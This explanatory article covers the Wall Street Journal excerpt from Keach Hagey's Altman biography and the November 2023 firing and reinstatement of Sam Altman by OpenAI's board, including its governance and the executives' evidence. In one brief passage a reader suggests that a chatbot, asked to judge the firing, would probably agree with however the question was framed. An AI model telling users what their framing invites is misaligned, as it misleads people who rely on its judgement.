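# The Wall Street Journal's 2025 book excerpt on Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI

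## What is the excerpt, and what happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

On 28 March 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* published "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI", an excerpt from a forthcoming biography of Altman by Keach Hagey, a *Journal* reporter. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Hagey set out to explain why OpenAI's board fired him on Friday 17 November 2023 and why it agreed to take him back the following Tuesday night. When the board fired Altman, it gave the public little more than a sentence of explanation.

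Hagey's main finding was that much of the board's evidence came from Altman's own senior executives: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who also sat on the board, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Al-Sibai's summary of the excerpt, *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, described the two of them sending large files of material to sympathetic directors. The blogger Reece (2025) noted that the directors felt unable to reveal that Murati had supplied "some of the most detailed evidence" of how Altman had failed as a manager. They had just made her interim chief executive, and within days she was siding with the staff who wanted Altman back. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, explained that this was news because Hagey has Murati and Sutskever starting the move against Altman, which people had commonly attributed to the directors from outside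 the company.

### Who talked to Hagey

*The Optimist* (Hagey, 2025) follows Altman from his childhood in St. Louis through Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he once ran, to OpenAI. W. W. Norton published the book on 20 May 2025, less than eight weeks after the excerpt appeared. Norton says Hagey drew on more than 200 interviews, while a library's description of the book gives the figure as more than 250, including interviews with Altman's family, friends, teachers and mentors. Both figures include interviews about the rest of Altman's life, so they are a poor guide to how many people told her about events in the boardroom. Al-Sibai wrote that the excerpt alone drew on dozens of interviews with insiders.

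Altman at first declined to take part in *The Optimist* but later did. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he mostly equivocated when Hagey asked him in interviews whether OpenAI's turn to profit had helped start the AI "arms race" it once hoped to avoid. Tim Wu, reviewing the book for *The New York Times*, called it critical, though written with Altman's cooperation.

Sutskever testified that he did not speak to Hagey for the excerpt and did not know who had. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his answers to a lawyer for OpenAI, who showed him the excerpt on 1 October 2025. The deposition, which is sworn questioning outside the courtroom, was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Hagey describes what Sutskever expected and felt at several points, so she must have relied on other people or documents for those passages.

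In *OpenAI #12*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, presumed from the article's content and timing that Murati was a source for it, though he added that he had no non-public information. Murati may well have talked to Hagey, but Hagey could also have learned details that came from Murati through any director who had seen her material.

### A nonprofit board in charge of a company

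None of OpenAI's investors had a vote on whether Altman kept his job, because of how the organisation had grown. Altman, Musk, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, they announced commitments of $1 billion and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it for some years. They had underestimated the cost of computing power. They had also received only about $130 million, by OpenAI's own account in The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

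In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes to investors and give equity to employees. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out as much as $1 billion, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, whose first legal duty was to OpenAI's Charter, a published statement of the organisation's principles. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

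OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any task a human can, benefits all of humanity. The board was also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had built AGI. The Economist noted that this decision had financial consequences, since Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, compared this with an ordinary company, where shareholders who dislike a board's decision can usually vote the directors out. OpenAI's investors could not do that, but they had informal leverage. They could withhold future money, and Microsoft could withhold the computers that ran OpenAI's products. The directors' power over Altman was close to complete on paper,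 but the company could not run for long without people who had no obligation to them.

(OpenAI has since changed the arrangement. Under the structure it announced in October 2025 and describes in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, but investors hold ordinary shares.)

### Six directors and four votes

On the morning of 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company, and the other three were independent directors who neither worked there nor held equity in it.

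| Director | Position in November 2023 | After the agreement of 21 November |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Chief executive again, no board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | Back at OpenAI, no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Off the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent; chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Still on the board |
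| Tasha McCauley | Independent; technology entrepreneur | Off the board |
| Helen Toner | Independent; Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Off the board |

The board had nine members earlier that year. SiliconANGLE (2023) listed the three who left: LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, venture capitalist Shivon Zilis, and Will Hurd, a former Texas congressman who was running for president. Hoffman said in March that he was stepping down to avoid the appearance of a conflict, because he had co-founded a competing AI company. But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) cited people familiar with the matter who said Altman had asked him to leave and was adamant about it. Altman did not respond to Semafor's request for comment, and Hoffman declined to comment.

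Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of the directors could add or remove members of the board. When the board had nine directors, that took five votes. By thezvi's count, five of the nine were loyal to Altman, not counting Sutskever, so a vote against Altman would have failed. Three of those five then left the board, leaving only Altman and Brockman. With six directors, a majority was four, so the three independent directors needed one more vote, and Sutskever's was the only one they could plausibly get.

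Altman seems to have wanted a bigger board, perhaps because he saw some danger in the small one. Several people told Semafor that he had been trying to add directors in the months before he was fired. Two more allies would have been enough to save him, since the four votes to remove him would not have been a majority of eight.

### The public events of 17 to 22 November

The board announced its decision on Friday 17 November in a statement on OpenAI's website. OpenAI (2023) reported that the directors had concluded, after "a deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. They gave no example. They named Murati interim chief executive and praised her. They also removed Brockman as chair but said he would stay at the company. He quit that evening. Microsoft had learned of the firing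 about a minute before everyone else, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023).

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, tried to calm the staff with a memo saying that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety ...". He attributed it to a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. This made the firing harder for outsiders to understand, because he had ruled out most of the obvious reasons for removing a chief executive so abruptly and had given no other.

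The pressure to reverse the decision was already public by then. Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, collected the weekend's reports, most of which relied on anonymous sources. Investors were planning to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and a cut in computing resources. Altman and Brockman were pitching a new company. The board had agreed in principle to resign and bring Altman back, then hesitated past a 5 p.m. Saturday deadline.

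On Sunday Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters for talks, and Murati and other executives were pressing the board to reinstate him. The directors refused. That night they replaced Murati, after barely two days, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. (Timelines date these two announcements to either 19 or 20 November, probably because they came so late in the evening.)

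Microsoft's offer extended to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow, so staff could now threaten to leave without much risk of being out of work. On Monday, they said in an open letter that they would go to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that the number of signatures grew from about 500 to more than 700 by the afternoon. The final count was about 745 of some 770 employees. A *Financial Times* report in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put it at 747, or 97 per cent.

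Sutskever, who had voted for the firing the previous Thursday, signed the letter and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Colleagues had put growing pressure on him over the weekend, according to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Murati joined the many employees posting "OpenAI is nothing without its people". That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner holding out. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the *Financial Times* that they were ready to test whether the staff would really quit.

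Shear, the board's own appointee, was not firmly behind it either. He promised an investigation into the firing, and *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says he threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. The same day, according to RTÉ's *Timeline*, sources told Reuters that the board had approached the head of Anthropic, a rival AI company, about taking the top job and merging the two companies. Nadella said on television that he would back Altman whether Altman ended up at OpenAI or at Microsoft. He told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and asked for changes in how OpenAI was governed.

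The standoff ended just after 10 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 21 November, when OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Many accounts date his return to Wednesday the 22nd because it was already Wednesday on the US east coast and in Europe. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023), the two sides had been negotiating since Saturday. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the firing who kept a seat. Neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board.

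The arrangement took formal effect on 29 November. Murati went back to being chief technology officer, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to the company that OpenAI published, Altman said he loved and respected Sutskever and had "zero ill will" towards him.

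## What did the excerpt say about the firing and its reversal?

Hagey's article opens with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman about AI safety believers inside OpenAI, and then turns to a disagreement on the board. For about a year, the directors could not settle on an AI safety expert to join them. Toner and McCauley felt that they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky OpenAI's models were. According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of Hagey's account, Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates, including Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. (The digest misspells several names, including Cotra's and McCauley's, so details that appear only there need some caution.)

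After the board shrank to six, the three insiders and the three independent directors each needed a vote from the other side to add anyone. Altman may have feared that a safety expert would side with Toner and McCauley. But the stalemate kept the board small enough for four people to remove him.

### Safety approvals for GPT-4

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed the risks of new models before release. In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that this board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which the public could not yet use. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, quotes a description of them as "somewhat controversial". Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one.

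Her check showed that Altman's statement was wrong, but not whether he knew that when he made it. Either way, it was a problem for the directors, who had little technical knowledge and relied on Altman to tell them which reviews had taken place.

Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the deployment safety board's approval. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) describes this as the model's first use outside OpenAI's controlled environment. Altman and Brockman then attended a six-hour board meeting without mentioning the breach, according to TBPN Digest, and an independent director heard about it afterwards in a hallway conversation.

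Summaries of the excerpt differ on how responsible Altman was for this. thezvi wrote that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* faults him only for failing to tell the board. The second complaint is easier to support, since Microsoft ran the test, but it holds only if Altman knew about the breach by the time of the meeting.

Hagey also reported that Altman had not told the board in advance about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Like the false statement about reviews and the failure to disclose a missed one, this omission left the directors with less information than they needed to supervise the company.

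### The OpenAI Startup Fund

In the summer of 2023, a director at a dinner party overheard someone mention the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invested in young AI companies. OpenAI had publicly announced the fund in 2021, but the directors did not know that Altman owned it. By Al-Sibai's account, they took months to find out.

Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) later used federal securities filings to describe the arrangement. Altman legally owned the fund, and neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit did. He had once called it a "corporate venture fund", which usually means a fund through which a company invests its own money. The fund launched in late 2021 and had $175 million in commitments by May 2023. Its investments included the video editor Descript and the legal tool Harvey.

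Outside investors, known as limited partners, put up most of the money in a fund of this kind and receive most of the profits, even though someone else owns the fund. The general partner chooses the investments and usually takes an annual fee and about a fifth of any profit. If the fund had doubled its $175 million, a fifth of the gain would have been $35 million.

Altman said he did not benefit from the fund, and TBPN Digest adds that he took neither a fee nor a share of the profits. OpenAI spokesperson Steve Sharpe also told Fortune, for *How much is OpenAI billionaire Sam Altman worth* (2024), that Altman would receive no financial benefit. Fortune noted that, according to regulatory filings, his ownership was more than 75 per cent, although he had not invested his own money.

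Some summaries of the excerpt are unclear about who stood to profit. Al-Sibai describes a fund that was allegedly not paying its intended investors, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says Altman's ownership meant that OpenAI's investors would see no profits. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the fund's money came from OpenAI partners such as Microsoft, and OpenAI itself was not an investor. Profits would therefore go to the people and companies that had invested in the fund. Other investors in OpenAI could have gained only if OpenAI had run the fund itself and taken the manager's share.

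The directors heard more than one reason for putting the fund in Altman's name. In TBPN Digest's version, OpenAI executives first called it a temporary tax measure and later said the fund was faster to set up that way. In a Platformer column on the excerpt, which appears in asator's *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?*, the journalist Casey Newton attributed the tax explanation to Altman and noted that the temporary arrangement had lasted two years. By February 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson had given the second reason publicly, telling Axios that the company had wanted to get started quickly and that the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name".

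If Altman made no money from the fund, the complaint against him is about control and disclosure. He controlled a $175 million fund carrying OpenAI's name and had not told the directors supervising him that he owned it. Axios asked whether he could have kept the fund if he had stayed fired, and whether any contract would have prevented that. OpenAI did not answer the question about a contract.

Altman gave up the fund the following month. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) cited a 29 March filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that he no longer owned or controlled it. Control went to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021. The fund had by then grown to more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. In a statement quoted by Quartz, OpenAI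 said the original structure was temporary and had "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

### How the evidence reached the independent directors

Soon after the directors learned who owned the fund, Sutskever made a rare call to Toner. According to Al-Sibai, he first suggested that she speak to Murati, rather than setting out his own complaints.

Murati told Toner that Altman's management style had caused years of dysfunction. One of her complaints was about Brockman, who reported to her but went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. Murati said that when she raised such problems with Altman, he brought OpenAI's head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for several weeks, until she made clear that she would not share her feedback with the board.

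The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* names the HR chief as Diane Yoon and shows that Sutskever later described the episode under the heading "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". A chief executive could have innocent reasons for bringing HR into a dispute with a senior colleague, so it matters how the meetings ended. In Al-Sibai's summary, Altman insisted that Yoon be present until Murati promised to keep certain information from the board. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* says only that Murati decided not to share her concerns. If Altman was pressing her for a promise, he was keeping the directors from hearing from one of the few people who could tell them how he ran the company.

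Sutskever then told Toner about his own loss of trust in Altman. One grievance concerned Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. According to thezvi's summary, Altman had promised both men that they could direct OpenAI's research, and the company lost months of productivity to the conflict. thezvi says Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman at this point.

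Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been "waiting for a moment when the board dynamics would allow" Altman's replacement. Board departures in 2023 gave him that opportunity by leaving him and the three independent directors with a majority.

According to Hagey, Altman was also interested in changing the board. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the article. Hagey reported that McCauley had not said this and, according to thezvi, called Altman's claim the most egregious of his alleged lies.

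The alleged lie could have changed who sat on the board, which helps explain why the independent directors would have taken it so seriously. Altman and Brockman had two of the four votes they needed to remove Toner. If Sutskever believed that McCauley already wanted Toner out, he would have seen his own vote as the fourth. (Sutskever later testified that he had supported Toner's removal, at least at one point.) The alleged lie also concerned something McCauley could check for herself.

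Another allegation involved GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. She asked the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who said he had not told Altman that. Murati had a screenshot of Altman's claim from Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff used.

The Decoder reports that Altman gave the incorrect information about GPT-4 Turbo to the board, but thezvi and Al-Sibai both describe a message to Murati. The board's public statement accused Altman of a lack of candour with the board itself. A false message to Murati would be evidence about his general honesty and his attitude to safety reviews, but not an example of what the statement described. thezvi thought that skipping the review was not crazy in itself, but objected to the alleged lie about the lawyer's opinion.

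Sutskever put the allegations into two long PDFs. The longer one, the 52-page Sutskever memo, covered Altman's conduct. It contained dozens of examples, many with screenshots, mostly from Murati. The other, the Brockman memo, was about Brockman. Sutskever sent the documents using a Gmail feature that makes an email delete itself, and later testified that he did so because he was worried about a leak.

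Toner heard Murati's complaints directly, then received a long document from Sutskever that appeared to support them. But much of it repeated what Murati had seen or heard, so it added less independent support than its length suggests. Sutskever's own dealings with Altman, such as the conflict over Pachocki and the remark about McCauley, were separate evidence.

### The vote of 16 November

The independent directors were not sure at first that they could trust Sutskever, who had been close to Altman for years. Al-Sibai writes that they told Sutskever they worried he might be a spy testing their loyalty. A spy could have exposed their plans before they had a majority.

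Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held a series of confidential video calls. On the last one, on Thursday 16 November, they voted to fire Altman and remove Brockman from the board. The Decoder links Brockman's removal to Murati's complaint that he had undermined her authority by going around her to Altman. The directors still expected Brockman to stay on as president, working under Murati as interim chief executive.

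The directors' plan for Murati to manage Brockman was optimistic. She had just told them that he would not respect her authority, and they had removed his closest ally and taken away his seat on the board.

### Why the board could not make the firing last

The directors were counting on Murati to calm employees while they looked for a permanent chief executive, according to a passage from Hagey's book that Reece quotes. They had reason to expect her support, since she had supplied much of the evidence. But thezvi's summary says they asked her to become interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman. She then had to answer questions from hundreds of confused employees, knowing little more than what was in the public statement.

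Hagey's explanation for the directors' silence is that they were protecting Murati, because an account of the reasons for the firing could have shown that she was a source. (Murati had said publicly that she was not involved in Altman's removal, a statement that The Decoder considered inconsistent with Hagey's reporting.)

The explanation is plausible for the HR meetings and the Slack messages, which would have identified Murati. But thezvi observed that it cannot explain why the directors kept their reasons from Murati herself. According to the summaries, they had also learned about the Startup Fund, the GPT-4 approvals and the test in India without her, so they could have given executives those examples without revealing that she had complained.

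At a meeting soon afterward, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would quit if they did neither. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors were reluctant to reveal their reasons. They were protecting Murati's identity, but she was now among those demanding an answer, and they were losing her support by staying silent.

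Sutskever had also misjudged the staff. Hagey wrote that he "had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer" and was "astounded" by their reaction. But he later testified that he had not expected strong feelings either way. Most employees had not seen the evidence that persuaded him, only a board removing a successful chief executive without giving an example of what he had done wrong. Some of Altman's supporters began calling it a coup.

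Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, whether or not the allegations were true. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, which would let staff sell their equity to outside investors, at a valuation of $86 billion according to TBPN Digest. In a later interview summarised in TWiT's *Optimist's gambit behind Sam Altman's OpenAI firing and triumphant return*, Hagey put the valuation at $90 billion. She said that employees "were looking at millions of dollars each" and thought their equity would be worthless if Altman left.

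The directors might have kept some support by explaining why they fired Altman, although it is hard to know how many employees would have cared more about complaints over safety paperwork or a venture fund than about their jobs and savings. Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, signed the staff letter calling for his return.

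## How did the excerpt change earlier explanations, and how was it received?

Hagey's excerpt appeared sixteen months after the firing. Reporters, employees and a former director had already offered several explanations, and the excerpt settled some of the differences between them. It also started a new argument among readers who accepted Hagey's facts, about whether those facts showed a board worried about AI safety or a board that had stopped believing its chief executive.

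### Safety, Q* and talk of a coup

The earliest theory was that the board thought OpenAI was moving too fast. At a staff meeting soon after the firing, Sutskever defended it as a way of keeping OpenAI to its mission of building AGI for everyone's benefit. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, which Casey Newton wrote the Monday after the firing, some employees took this as a sign that the board objected to the pace of development. Toner and McCauley had also worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each charitable dollar and was an early funder of research into the dangers of advanced AI. The weekend before Newton's article, The Atlantic published an account by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel. Willison wrote in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that their account strongly supported the theory of a split between commercial speed and cautious research.

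Shear contradicted the theory within hours of becoming chief executive. He wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that", but he did not say what the reasoning was. He was still asking the directors for evidence, so he was presumably repeating what they had told him.

On 22 November, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) gave a more dramatic account. It cited two people who said that several staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery came from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which reportedly could solve grade-school math problems. The text carried by OODA Loop shows that Reuters' sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances, but many people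 repeated the story as though the letter had caused the firing.

In their accounts of Hagey's article, thezvi, The Decoder and DeepLearning.AI do not include Q* among the reasons for Altman's firing. Toner had already rejected the idea that a technical advance had frightened the directors.

Within hours of the firing, OpenAI staff were calling it a coup by Sutskever in messages, according to *Comment on OpenAI leaders warned of abusive behavior before Sam Altman’s ouster*, a machine-made summary of a Washington Post report by autotldr. The excerpt partly supports this, since Sutskever wanted Altman replaced and waited to act until the board was small enough. But he relied on Murati for most of the screenshots in his memo, which doesn't fit a coup by him alone.

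### Reports about Altman's executives

The Post's December 2023 report, by Nitasha Tiku, was closer to what Hagey later found. A few senior leaders had gone to the board that autumn and alleged that Altman was "psychologically abusive" and had created "pockets of chaos and delays", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Leaders Warned of Abusive Behavior before Sam Altman’s Firing* (2023). The Post's two sources, who were familiar with the board's thinking, said the complaints included pitting employees against each other, according to Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*. The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster* noted that some directors also felt Altman had lied to them.

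Within a month of the firing, the public knew that executives had complained and that directors felt deceived, but not which executives had complained or what evidence they had.

On 7 March 2024, *The New York Times* reported that Murati had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before he was fired (Isaac, 2024). According to a summary in Fortune (2024), she had also written Altman a private memo questioning his management, and the board had relied partly on her criticism to force him out.

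Murati rejected an earlier story that gave her a "pivotal role" in Altman's firing. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) quotes her calling it "the previous board's efforts to scapegoat me with anonymous and misleading claims".

Hagey's reporting on how much evidence Murati supplied makes it hard to believe that she had little to do with the firing. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 813 transcript* (2025), Hagey added that Murati looked over the board's plan for announcing the firing and asked why it did not include telling Microsoft. Murati then had to tell Microsoft herself, before Altman knew.

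But the excerpt also supports Murati on who made the first approach. The *Times* reported that she approached the board, whereas in Hagey's account Sutskever suggested that Toner speak to her. Hagey told TWiT that the board had asked for Murati's feedback, which Murati said she had already given Altman directly. According to *OpenAI Saga Part 4*, a blog post based largely on another Hagey interview, Murati expected the directors to get Altman an executive coach. If that is right, she gave them much of their case against Altman without asking them to fire him. Transformer's statement that Murati and Sutskever "instigated" the removal therefore fits Sutskever better than Murati.

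### The WilmerHale review

The review Altman had agreed to as part of his return ended the same week as the *Times* story. OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors.

A finding that the directors did not have to fire Altman leaves open whether they were entitled to. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI also said the review had found that the decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". The statement also ruled out concerns about the company's finances, the pace of its technology development, and what it had told investors, customers or partners.

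The excerpt agrees with WilmerHale's investigation that the directors had lost trust in Altman. It is harder to reconcile with the investigation's finding that product safety concerns did not motivate the firing, because two of the directors' complaints were about safety reviews. The two accounts are compatible if WilmerHale meant that the directors did not think a particular product was dangerous. Because no report was published, outsiders cannot check what the firm meant or which allegations it examined.

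Critics have since questioned how thorough the review was. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi discussed a 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker*, called the review "mostly fake" and said it had focused on possible crimes. Altman told the magazine he believed that the directors who joined after his return had all received oral briefings on the findings. An unnamed person called this "an absolute, outright lie".

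### What Toner had already said

Toner gave her first long interview about the firing to *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, ten months before the excerpt. She accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI replied that it was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues" and pointed to the WilmerHale findings.

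Much of what readers took from Hagey in 2025 was already in Toner's interview, usually with less detail.

| Subject | Toner, May 2024 | What Hagey added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The directors learned of the release on Twitter | Little |
| OpenAI Startup Fund | Altman had not told the board that he owned it | The dinner-party remark and the months of changing explanations |
| Safety processes | Altman gave the board inaccurate information | One approval out of three for GPT-4, and the test in India |
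| Toner's seat | Altman lied to other directors to push her out | He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner gone |
| Executives' complaints | Two unnamed executives came forward with screenshots | Their names, and the fact that most screenshots were Murati's |

Toner also said that employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics, according to Quartz. Hagey's report that the HR chief sat in on Murati's meetings added a specific example of what Toner may have had in mind.

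Toner said that when Altman began lying about her, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". The alleged lie about McCauley may have hardened their view, but by her account it did not start the discussion.

The excerpt's largest additions were how much Murati was involved and that the board wanted to protect her. Until then, the directors' silence had looked like incompetence, legal caution or a lack of evidence. thezvi called the board's reliance on Murati's support "the big new fact".

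### Was the firing about safety?

Hagey's article opens with a dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the firing. Thiel told Altman that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone, had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky. According to The Decoder, Altman dismissed the idea of a takeover by safety advocates and pointed to Musk's departure in 2018.

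thezvi objected that this opening gives readers the wrong explanation. The board fired Altman over ordinary misconduct by a chief executive, he argued, and Altman's allies had invented the story of a plot by effective altruists. He thought Thiel probably said and believed what Hagey reported, but that it was false and had nothing to do with the decision. He worried that many people would stop reading before the article reached the actual reasons.

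The staff letter is some evidence for thezvi's view. Nearly all employees signed a demand for Altman's return, which would be odd if Yudkowsky's ideas had won over half of OpenAI, even allowing for the money the employees stood to lose. Hagey did say that the company was "full of" people close to effective altruism or the wider AI safety community, but they did not act as a bloc to keep Altman out.

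thezvi also made a concession that complicates his argument. Stories like Thiel's may have made Altman paranoid, he wrote, and so led him to try to force Toner off the board. In that case fear of the safety movement helped to cause the firing, through Altman's behaviour rather than the directors' beliefs.

The Decoder concluded that the same article "adds weight to earlier reports that AI safety concerns were central", citing the safety procedures that Altman had allegedly bypassed. It also mentioned the resignation of the safety researcher Jan Leike and complaints about rushed testing of the GPT-4o model, but both date from 2024 and cannot have influenced the vote in November 2023.

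The allegations about the Startup Fund's ownership and the remark about McCauley had no bearing on whether a model was safe. Those about the GPT-4 approvals and the test in India did, but the board's complaint there was also that Altman had misinformed it or kept quiet. If he had told the directors that the deployment safety board had approved only one of the three enhancements and that he wanted to release them all anyway, the dispute would have been about safety rather than his honesty. Hagey does not describe a dispute like that.

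Thezvi is probably right that the directors did not fire Altman over a dispute about what to release. But it matters that safety was a subject of the alleged falsehoods, because the board existed to judge whether OpenAI's technology was safe and beneficial. A false report about a safety review interfered with that job more directly than one about an ordinary business matter would have.

Hagey's view lies between the two. In the TWiT interview on 2 April 2025, she said effective altruism was "not a driving force". However, before ChatGPT came out, the directors had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 passing an advanced high-school biology test, and she thought it had sobered them. They began to believe that AGI might arrive sooner than expected and that their jobs were important. Hagey said this "colored how they behaved", because they thought it unacceptable to be lied to in such a position.

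Hagey put the year-long struggle over board seats first among the causes of the firing, and Al-Sibai also read the excerpt as a story of power struggles. When the host suggested that the board had acted against OpenAI's shift toward profit, she disagreed because the for-profit subsidiary already existed.

Some of the trouble here comes from the word "safety", which Hagey said she found slippery. She recalled asking Altman in one of their first interviews what it meant to him. He answered, in her paraphrase, that it meant a world that is better off with AI than without it. This startled her because he was then talking a lot about the risk of human extinction. By his definition, a popular product with few safeguards could count as safe, and a missed review would matter much less than it did to Toner.

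### Did the directors have to fire him?

In thezvi's view, either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what had happened. He pasted Hagey's article into Claude 3.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, and its answer was that the decision appeared justified and necessary "from their perspective", though poorly executed. One of his readers replied that a chatbot would probably say yes to any question put that way. The objection is fair, and thezvi had also asked the model to assume that the article was accurate and to judge by its contents.

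It is also possible that the directors described events truthfully but had other reasonable options, such as a formal warning or an outside investigation before the vote. WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is consistent with this.

Hagey also seems to allow for this possibility. She spoke to Newton and his co-host Kevin Roose in Hard Fork's *Tech Stock Shock + Solving the Mystery of OpenAI's "Blip"* (2025). According to a digest of the episode, she suggested that none of Altman's actions warranted firing on its own and that the decision came from a loss of trust. Toner, one of the four directors who fired him, had described the same process. She said Altman could always give an innocuous explanation for each incident, until the directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

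A pattern of behavior is harder to prove than a single act, and the evidence for it depends on who picks the examples. Sutskever, who wanted Altman removed, picked many of the examples used against Altman.

Some reviewers thought Hagey's book was, if anything, lenient towards Altman. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* said she explained away some of his behaviour as an aversion to conflict. Transformer found her "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word".

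Altman, who had given interviews for the book, posted about it on X in April 2025. *OpenAI Saga Part 4* took the post as confirmation that the book was authentic, but acknowledging the book does not mean he accepted its account of his firing. He had told Hagey that he would never read it.

### Could any board have removed him?

Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine accepted Hagey's facts but disagreed with thezvi's conclusion that a board should fire a chief executive who lies to directors about other directors to gain control of the board, "pretty much no matter what". Levine answered, "No! Wrong! Not no matter what!" in Bloomberg's *Is DOGE Securities Fraud?* (2025).

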